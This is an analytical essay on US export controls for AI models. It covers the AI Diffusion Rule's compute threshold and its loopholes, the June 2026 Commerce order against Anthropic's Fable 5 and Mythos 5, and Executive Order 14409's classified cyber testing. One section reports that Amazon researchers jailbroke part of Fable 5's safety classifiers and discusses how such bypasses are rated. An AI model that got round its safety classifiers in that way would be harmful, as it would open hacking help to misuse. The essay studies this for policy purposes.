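A threshold based on a developer's spending is difficult to use in export controls because an export licence covers a particular item. The developer's spending does not determine what a foreign army could do with a given model's weights. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year and Heron's developer spends $3 billion. Every model it makes would need a licence, including a small one that only transcribes speech. A domestic law might require just a few extra pages in a report for that model, but an export control could stop its sale. Meanwhile, a start-up that spent $50 million and trained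 a strong model on the answers of a better one could export it freely.

BIS could use spending to decide which developers must report their new models, but it would need a second trigger to decide which models need a licence. A spending test might work better for foreign customers, because BIS could require licences only for those with large AI budgets. The 12 million TPP threshold already works similarly. Renting the roughly 760 H100s needed to reach it costs about $13 million a year at $2 an hour each, so most small Chinese customers will stay below it. Rented capacity is also easier to check than a research budget, because the data centre operator knows how many chips it has rented out.

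## The AI Diffusion Rule: training compute and the best open model

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first general export control on AI models. It required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The threshold applied to each model separately, unlike a spending trigger.

BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how companies would have responded to it. But most of the ways around the rule come from three decisions BIS had to make to apply the compute limit: which operations count, when the limit should rise, and how to treat models built on other models.

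### Who needed a licence

The requirement applied to every destination. Companies based in 18 friendly places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, were exempt if they met security conditions. BIS would by default refuse license applications for customers based anywhere else. It justified this strictness by arguing that weights are easy to copy, so a terrorist group that got them once could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

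The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law, which included nearly all the best chips. It did not restrict using a model through a website or programming interface. It also did not stop American laboratories from employing foreigners, because BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 other places from the deemed-export requirement for weights.

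Most of the rule was about chips. BIS gave each country that was neither a close ally nor under an arms embargo a default allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A data-centre company that passed a security review could install more, up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per country by 2027. BIS set the company allowances to stay roughly twelve months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to require. The chip limits supported the rule's controls on model weights, which would achieve little if a buyer could train an equivalent model at home.

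### The choice of 10^26

According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the 10^26 figure came from Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold, which was to last only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The order's main definition described dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Developers could not easily tell whether a model met that description, but they could count the operations used to train it. The European Union presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above a limit ten times lower, 10^25, and China's October 2026 draft uses 10^26.

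BIS kept the American limit of 10^26 operations partly because a lower one would have controlled models that foreigners could already get. Companies had stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered models of that size too. Government experts also agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities. In early 2025 the limit therefore fell between the models already widespread and the generation about to arrive.

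BIS gave two reasons for using compute. Research had found that models trained with more of it tend to perform better, and developers set a "compute budget" before training starts. BIS also said it would consider any better measures that might appear. It did not argue that compute is hard to fake, although the arithmetic suggests it is.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text one token at a time, and each token takes two steps. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is therefore:

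Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

BIS included this formula in the control-list entry, using a single-layer model as its example. For a planned model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 9.9 × 10^25, which is 1 per cent below the limit. Later training also counts, so if the developer trained the model on another 400 billion tokens, the total would be just over 10^26 and the model would need a licence.

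The formula works well for models whose makers have published the figures:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Planned model in the example | 500 billion | 33 trillion | 9.9 × 10^25 |

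Meta's own figure for Llama is also 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, so the estimate counts only that part.

Officials could check a developer's compute figure against its chip use. DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 match the estimate in the table if the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is believable. A developer would need about 32,500 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Hiding a run of that size would mean falsifying the chip logs, the electricity bills and probably a cloud company's invoices.

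There is much more room to argue about which operations belong in the total. BIS excluded collecting and selecting training data, so a developer could use a large model to pick the best tenth of a huge collection of text without counting that computation. The entry also doesn't mention abandoned training runs, which presumably don't count.

BIS tried to account for distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train that model.

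Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a student model on the answers of a closed teacher that took 8 × 10^25. If those answers account for 12 per cent of the student's training, the total is at least 1.3 × 10^26 and the student needs a licence. If they account for 9 per cent, the total is 5 × 10^25 and it doesn't. Developers often use a teacher's answers only in the last stage of training, which can be a very small share of the total, so for many distilled models the teacher's operations would not have counted.

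Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. The model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Producing the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the weights. Because the attempts are unpublished data from an earlier version of the same model, the computation used to produce them would probably count once it passed the 10 per cent mark, but BIS did not address the case.

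### How the limit would have risen

A fixed limit of 10^26 would soon have covered closed models no better than models anyone could download. BIS therefore tied the limit to the best open-weight model. It said in the rule's preamble that closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model" would not be controlled, because nobody would bother to steal them.

The control-list entry exempts a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. Officials would judge what counts as a match from "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The limit could rise in this way, but BIS specified that it should not fall as methods improve.

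Suppose a model called Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit rises to that figure and Heron needs no licence. If the best open model is better than Heron but its maker has published a training method that needs only 5 × 10^25 operations, the limit stays at 10^26 and Heron still needs a licence, even though any foreign buyer can download a better model. Under the preamble's description, Heron would not have needed a licence in either case.

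Open models can catch up by using more compute or by using it more efficiently, but only using more compute would have raised the rule's limit. Catching up through efficiency was already realistic when BIS issued the rule. Less than three weeks earlier, DeepSeek had published V3 with a detailed account of its methods. V3 was competitive with leading American models, but its training used about a thirtieth of the compute limit.

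The entry could also exempt a model more capable than the best open model. BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods that produced more capable models with the same compute. Suppose a developer publishes last year's model, which would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match using public methods. It then uses its secret methods to train a much better model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations and keeps the weights closed. The new model is below the raised limit, so the developer can export it.

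The moving limit thus required capability evaluation, which the rule used compute to avoid. Officials would have had to rank the open models and estimate what it would take to match the best of them, though they would not have had to test the model being exported. An exporter could ask BIS for a ruling or classify its own model using published BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. American developers would have benefited from high scores for open models, including Chinese ones, because a higher limit would have freed more of their own products from controls.

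### Models built on open ones

Many companies download an open model, train it further for their own purposes and keep the result private. BIS didn't want to require a licence for every such product. It exempted closed models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a larger total, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself would normally prevail.)

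If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with another 2.4 × 10^25, the total is 1.14 × 10^26, which is over the general limit. The resulting model is exempt because the added training is small enough. A company that used the same total to train a model from scratch would need a licence.

It is unclear what the 25 per cent is a share of. The law firm Perkins Coie reads it as a share of the total training operations. The entry refers to the operations "defined in Note 2", but two of its passages could be Note 2. One defines an operation, which supports the law firm's reading, and the other sets the number of operations needed to match the best open model. The two readings could give different allowances for very large open models.

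### Better models from less compute

Compute and ability are related, but BIS qualified the link, saying there was a consensus that more compute improves performance "given a fixed model architecture". In practice, developers change their architectures, data and training methods.

DeepSeek V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison, and took less than a tenth as many operations to train. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the eight-month rate has continued since January 2025, a developer could now match a model trained with 10^26 operations at that time using about 1.4 × 10^25. At the fourteen-month rate, it would take about 3 × 10^25. Both figures are well under the limit.

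A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek published R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. On a hard American mathematics competition, V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems and R1 solved 80 per cent. DeepSeek later disclosed that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had needed. If another company had given V3 the same extra training and kept the weights private, the rule would have exempted the new model under both the 10^26 limit and the allowance for derived models.

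Users can improve a model's results without further training. DeepSeek raised the score of an early version of R1 from 71 to 87 per cent by having it attempt each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. A foreign buyer with many chips can therefore get better results from the same weights than a buyer with few, and a count of training compute made before export would not reveal the difference.

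DeepSeek also used R1 to train a much smaller open model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The smaller model then solved 73 per cent of the competition problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model with reinforcement learning, it solved only 47 per cent. The examples were a tiny part of the smaller model's total training, far below the 10 per cent at which BIS would have started to count R1's compute.

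These results come from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They don't prove that a cheap model could help someone make a pathogen, which depends on different knowledge. But software flaws are also fairly easy to check automatically, because an attack on a test computer either works or fails. Cyberattack, one of the dangers BIS named, is therefore a likely area for the same kind of improvement.

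Compute is still a fair guide to which models are at the frontier. The leading laboratories use both better methods and more compute, so their largest models tend to be the strongest and the most expensive to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took several times 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish their training compute, but their current flagship models almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations too. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which xAI already had in 2024, can perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

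A limit of 10^26 would therefore catch today's leading closed models but miss a growing number of models that can do what the leaders could do a year or two ago. The limit suits BIS's aim, which was to delay the spread of the newest abilities, reasonably well. It would not suit the aim of permanently keeping a particular ability, such as breaking into badly defended networks, out of foreign hands.

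### Why published weights were free

The EAR normally exclude published material, so BIS would have had to change their scope to control open weights. It also concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Small research groups were using open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built leading translation programs on them.

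A closing clause in the rule's conditions for approved data centres exempts the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" from all of them. The clause is reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the amendments.

The exemption covered published weights however capable the model was. If Heron's developer had asked to send the weights to one bank in Brazil, BIS would have presumed that it should refuse, because the weights might leak from the bank. If the developer had instead posted the same weights on a public website, it would have needed no licence, and the bank could have downloaded them, as could any army or criminal group that BIS was worried about.

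A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to charge for it, and would rarely give it away just to avoid a licence. But some companies publish strong models as a business strategy, and would have done so regardless of the licence requirement.

BIS also expected some warning before an open model became dangerous. In the preamble, it cites a 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, and promises that the government will keep monitoring the risks of open models. NTIA described closed models as good indicators of what open ones might later be able to do. If testers found that a new closed model could help make a weapon, officials would have some months to act before anyone published an equally capable open model. But the rule did not give them the legal power to stop its publication.

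By 2026 the argument for not restricting open models was more about China. In August Tech Brew reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models and that, according to leaks, it did not cover open-weight ones. The outlet suggested that the administration might want more American open models after a controversy over Chinese ones. On this view, restricting American releases would only lead developers worldwide to build on Chinese models, whose release US rules cannot stop.

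That argument is strong when a Chinese laboratory has already published an equally good model, but much weaker when an American model is clearly ahead, because publishing it lets Chinese developers train it further or use its outputs to train other models. An exemption could cover only open models that are no more capable than those already available. BIS applied roughly that reasoning to closed models, but doing the same for open models would require officials to test them before release.

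### Non-enforcement and repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and damaged relations with other countries. BIS also promised to replace the rule.

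The complaint about foreign relations applies much more to the chip allowances than to the control on weights. The allowances set limits on how much American computing power dozens of countries could import, while 18 others faced no such limit. None of the announced reasons concerned how accurately training compute measures ability.

For the next eighteen months, the control on weights stayed in the regulations, but officials did not enforce it. A company that exported a large closed model in that period was relying on an instruction to officials rather than a change in the law, and a later administration could have withdrawn that instruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended this uncertainty on 19 November 2026 by formally repealing the Diffusion Rule as part of its rule on remote access to chips. It said the repeal formalised the decision of May 2025, and its summary of the new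 rule includes no replacement control on model weights.

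## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: case-by-case judgment

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could have access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials chose the two models on their own judgment rather than by a published criterion such as the compute limit in the Diffusion Rule, which was still on the books but unenforced. According to Rozenshtein, the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

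### Eighteen days

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on sale to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter, so it took effect at once. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence to send the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". That term covers most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including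 Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The organisations listed in an annex no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Lutnick had changed the licence requirement itself rather than granting licences under it, so the trigger now depended on the recipient as well as the model.

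Fable 5 stayed under export controls, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This is understandable because Commerce could vet a short list of companies but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the eighteen days down to two weeks. S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial, which was true only until 30 June.

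### Emerging technology and military intelligence

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned whether Commerce had followed that section's procedure. Their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, says the act requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. Commerce gave no public notice, and the head of BIS later testified that there had been no interagency review. If those requirements applied to its order, Commerce did not meet them.

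The other ground was an EAR provision on military intelligence. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern. But the letter also applied to people with no link to those countries or to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant. The Harvard Law Review also objects that the letter did not specify the military-intelligence use.

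Commerce could have argued that a control limited to named countries could be evaded, since a Russian agency can open an account through a company in Canada. That concern is reasonable for any online service and would support a wider control than usual, but hardly one that covered Anthropic's own foreign staff while they were trying to fix the problem.

It is also unclear what item Commerce was controlling. The Diffusion Rule had covered weights, but Lutnick's letter named the "models". Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify that other item. The firm suggests that BIS could instead publish an entry in the control list's holding category for such cases. Other developers could then compare their models with the entry's technical thresholds.

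### Remote use as an export

Commerce required a licence for remote use, which departed from the BIS opinions on cloud computing that had let Chinese companies rent chips. BIS had applied the same reasoning to online software, as long as the customer didn't receive a copy, and companies built the online software industry on that understanding. Latham & Watkins quotes one opinion that describes customers who use an application "in the cloud, without downloading it".

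The opinions answered particular companies' questions, and Latham & Watkins says BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. Commerce therefore had some room to treat a powerful AI model differently from an online spreadsheet. But it did so in a private letter and left the opinions on its website, so other companies could not tell whether the old opinions still applied.

Rozenshtein considers three things the order might have controlled: the models' weights, dangerous answers, and access itself. Weights fit export law best, but a control on them would affect the employees who handle them, not ordinary customers. Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could count as controlled technical information, but whether that justified a ban on all foreign use would depend on how well Anthropic's filters blocked such answers. A control on access had the weakest legal basis, but it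 was the only one that would plainly require Anthropic to cut off foreign customers who receive nothing sensitive, such as someone in Paris who wants a contract translated.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, said the letter was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models looks increasingly shaky*. If the letter didn't restrict that access, Anthropic shut off more than it had to. Reddie (2026) allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. But few companies would rely on a doubtful reading of an order when they had been threatened with prosecution.

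### What the bypass exposed

Both sides agree that another company's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The company was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded.

The government first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an administration official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks claimed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export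 controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic says the finding was minor. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique unlocked some routine defensive work inside that margin and none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. The company distinguishes a narrow bypass like this from a universal one, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June, although Anthropic thinks someone probably will.

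Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models it tested could do that too, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are Anthropic's tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. Its description also became less reassuring. On 12 June it mentioned only minor flaws that were already known, and it first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes the worry as access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws. Still, Anthropic named the models it had compared, so a rival or a government laboratory with Amazon's report could check the result. The administration published no comparable evidence for the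 phrase "cyber weapon".

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a bypass, and did not mention being asked to pause. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. That could be true without contradicting Sacks, since officials may have changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

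The repair took less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

### Capability or added risk

The factual dispute reflects a disagreement about what should count as dangerous. Under a capability standard, the government controls any model that can do something sensitive, such as find exploitable flaws. Under an added-risk standard, it controls only models that give adversaries something they can't already get.

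Suppose officials test models on 100 hidden software flaws and treat a score of 50 or more as dangerous. A new model finds 72. If the best model that foreigners can already use finds 70, the capability standard covers the new model, but the added-risk standard probably doesn't. If the best model they can already use finds only 20, both standards cover the new model.

For Fable 5, the answer depends on which abilities officials count:

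| What officials assess | Capability standard | Added-risk standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with few safeguards | Control | Control |
| Fable 5, counting only what Amazon's technique unlocked | Control | No control |
| Fable 5, assuming that someone finds a universal bypass | Control | Control |

The first row is fairly uncontroversial, because Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model. The second depends on its comparison tests being right. Kimi K2.7 is the most important model in those tests because it comes from a Chinese company, so Washington can't restrict it as it could GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, withholding that ability from foreigners achieves very little.

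Commerce did not apply the capability standard consistently. If finding those flaws was enough to justify control, the makers of GPT-5.5 and other American models should have received letters too, but the government reportedly had no plan to send them any.

The best case for the order is in the table's last row. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, officials learned that researchers had bypassed part of its protection. The strongest hacking model in the world was behind that protection, and one narrow bypass makes a broader one somewhat more likely. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. This argument is about the added risk from what adversaries might soon get, and it doesn't depend on whether Amazon's finding was trivial.

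Anthropic answered that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that it keeps customer data for 30 days so it can trace misuse. A developer can also end remote access, which it cannot do once weights have been exported. If a universal bypass had appeared, Anthropic could have switched Fable 5 off within hours, as it showed on 12 June. An attacker might have found valuable flaws by then and would still know about them after the shutdown. How much that matters depends on how quickly Anthropic would notice the bypass, which officials would have needed to estimate before deciding.

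Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion, "capability gain", is an added-risk test, since a bypass scores low if weaker models or other common tools can do the same thing. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. The list seems sensible, although the companies writing it would benefit from a scale that rates most bypasses as minor.

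An added-risk standard can miss gradual gains. If each new model is only 5 per cent better than the best one already available, no single release adds much, yet after fourteen releases ability has nearly doubled. Officials could prevent this by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as what was available two years earlier, but they would then be controlling things that adversaries already have. The capability standard does not miss gradual gains and is simpler to apply, because officials need to test only one model, but it eventually covers almost every model on the market.

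### Who assessed the risk

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to. BIS can send an is-informed letter without involving the other departments that review licence applications, so the letter that removed the models from the market got less formal scrutiny than a request to export them would have.

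Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global, and he attributed the decision to "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing centre.

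Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might have praised the safeguards and still considered the model too dangerous to release. It might also have done some of the testing after 12 June. But Kessler did not describe any CAISI assessment that supported the order.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

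### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company filed the case in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

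Legion LegalTech's main claim was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Legion argued that no entry on the control list covers access to a model in the cloud. Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reported that Legion also said other leading models had the same ability. Arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers was probably Legion's best route, because the act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agency decisions.

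Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court decided whether using a model remotely is an export, and Commerce could use the same legal theory again. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An eighteen-day order is hard to challenge because it can end before a judge reaches the main question.

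### The price of discretion

Commerce acted three days after the models' release. An ordinary rule would have taken months, and a real weakness could have caused harm by then. The department could also adjust the order as it learned more, and did so in June by readmitting selected companies. Because Commerce had published no limit, Anthropic could not build a slightly weaker model to stay under one, as Nvidia had done with the H20 chip.

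Speed matters most when the harm is permanent, for example if a company is about to send its weights abroad. This order restricted a service that the company could suspend at any time. It also took the models away from people using them for defence. Security leaders complained in an open letter that American cybersecurity professionals had lost them too, and Axios reported that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

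A developer can't calculate whether it will receive such a letter, so its safest strategy is to stay on good terms with officials. On 30 June Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, a share of its computing power and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. On the day Lutnick partly lifted the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing, when he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process in President Trump's executive order. Trump had signed that order ten days before the letter.

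Some of those promises may well make the models safer. But officials obtained them by bargaining with one company, and another might get better or worse terms for reasons unrelated to its models. Anthropic had particular cause to worry about this because the Pentagon had blacklisted it earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order as proof that the blacklisting was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it is unclear why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models.

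On balance, the order seems more likely to have been a hurried reaction to an alarming report than a plan to punish Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and Commerce lifted the controls soon after Anthropic improved its safeguards. OpenAI's restricted release suggests that officials were worried about other developers' models too. Outsiders still can't rule out favouritism, because Commerce did not publish a standard that would let them check whether it treats comparable models the same way.

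Five Democratic senators asked for such a standard on 3 August, in a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They gave the administration 30 days to explain how it decides that a model is too risky, which officials decide and how a company can contest the decision. They asked for criteria that separate "isolated jailbreaks" from weaknesses a developer can repair and from abilities that create unacceptable risk. They also asked what legal authority the government relies on when it requests changes to a model while threatening export controls.

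The senators warned that unpredictable controls push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June order. A single share price is weak evidence, but customers do have an incentive to switch. A company that lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening might well prefer an open-weight model that it can run on its own computers, because neither the developer nor the US government can turn it off.

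Anthropic's statement of 12 June says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls on 30 June did not create such a process. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, points out that the withdrawal set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave companies no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

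## Executive Order 14409: secret capability tests and the limits of testing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to build the kind of technical test that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic lacked. The order sets up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. It is not an export control, so a model that officials label dangerous under it can still go to customers abroad unless another rule forbids it. But the order is the clearest American attempt to use measured ability to decide which models get special treatment, and an export control based on ability would face the same measurement problems.

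### From classified tests to a 30-day review

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA, the Treasury and the agency that defends civilian networks must develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyber abilities. They also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have reached that level, after consulting other officials.

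Only cyber ability counts. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not get the label.

Under the voluntary part of the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. These partners can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have the model.

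The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' head start may last. An earlier draft allowed 90 days instead of 30. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that David Sacks said the shorter period would let laboratories comply "without delaying new model releases". That is true only if the partners' head start is also short, or if the developer would have spent the time on its own testing anyway.

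The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But developers can't stop the NSA from assessing a model that is already on sale. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

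The label carries no legal penalty. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and calls the review "voluntary" in name only. Its main evidence besides the Anthropic order is OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6, which lasted about two weeks before officials cleared the model for a broad launch.

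The order also doesn't change officials' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department can still use export law to restrict a model whose developer declines a review. A classified test score could therefore be the reason for an export control without being its published trigger.

### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the details of the review by its 1 August deadline and presented them to a group of companies on 4 August, but it has not published them. The main document is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Everything publicly known about its contents comes from people who attended the briefings.

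Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably qualify.

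"State of the art" depends on how a model compares with others, so a model could meet the condition in March and no longer meet it in September without having changed. A rule based on a fixed score would keep covering that model for as long as it remained dangerous.

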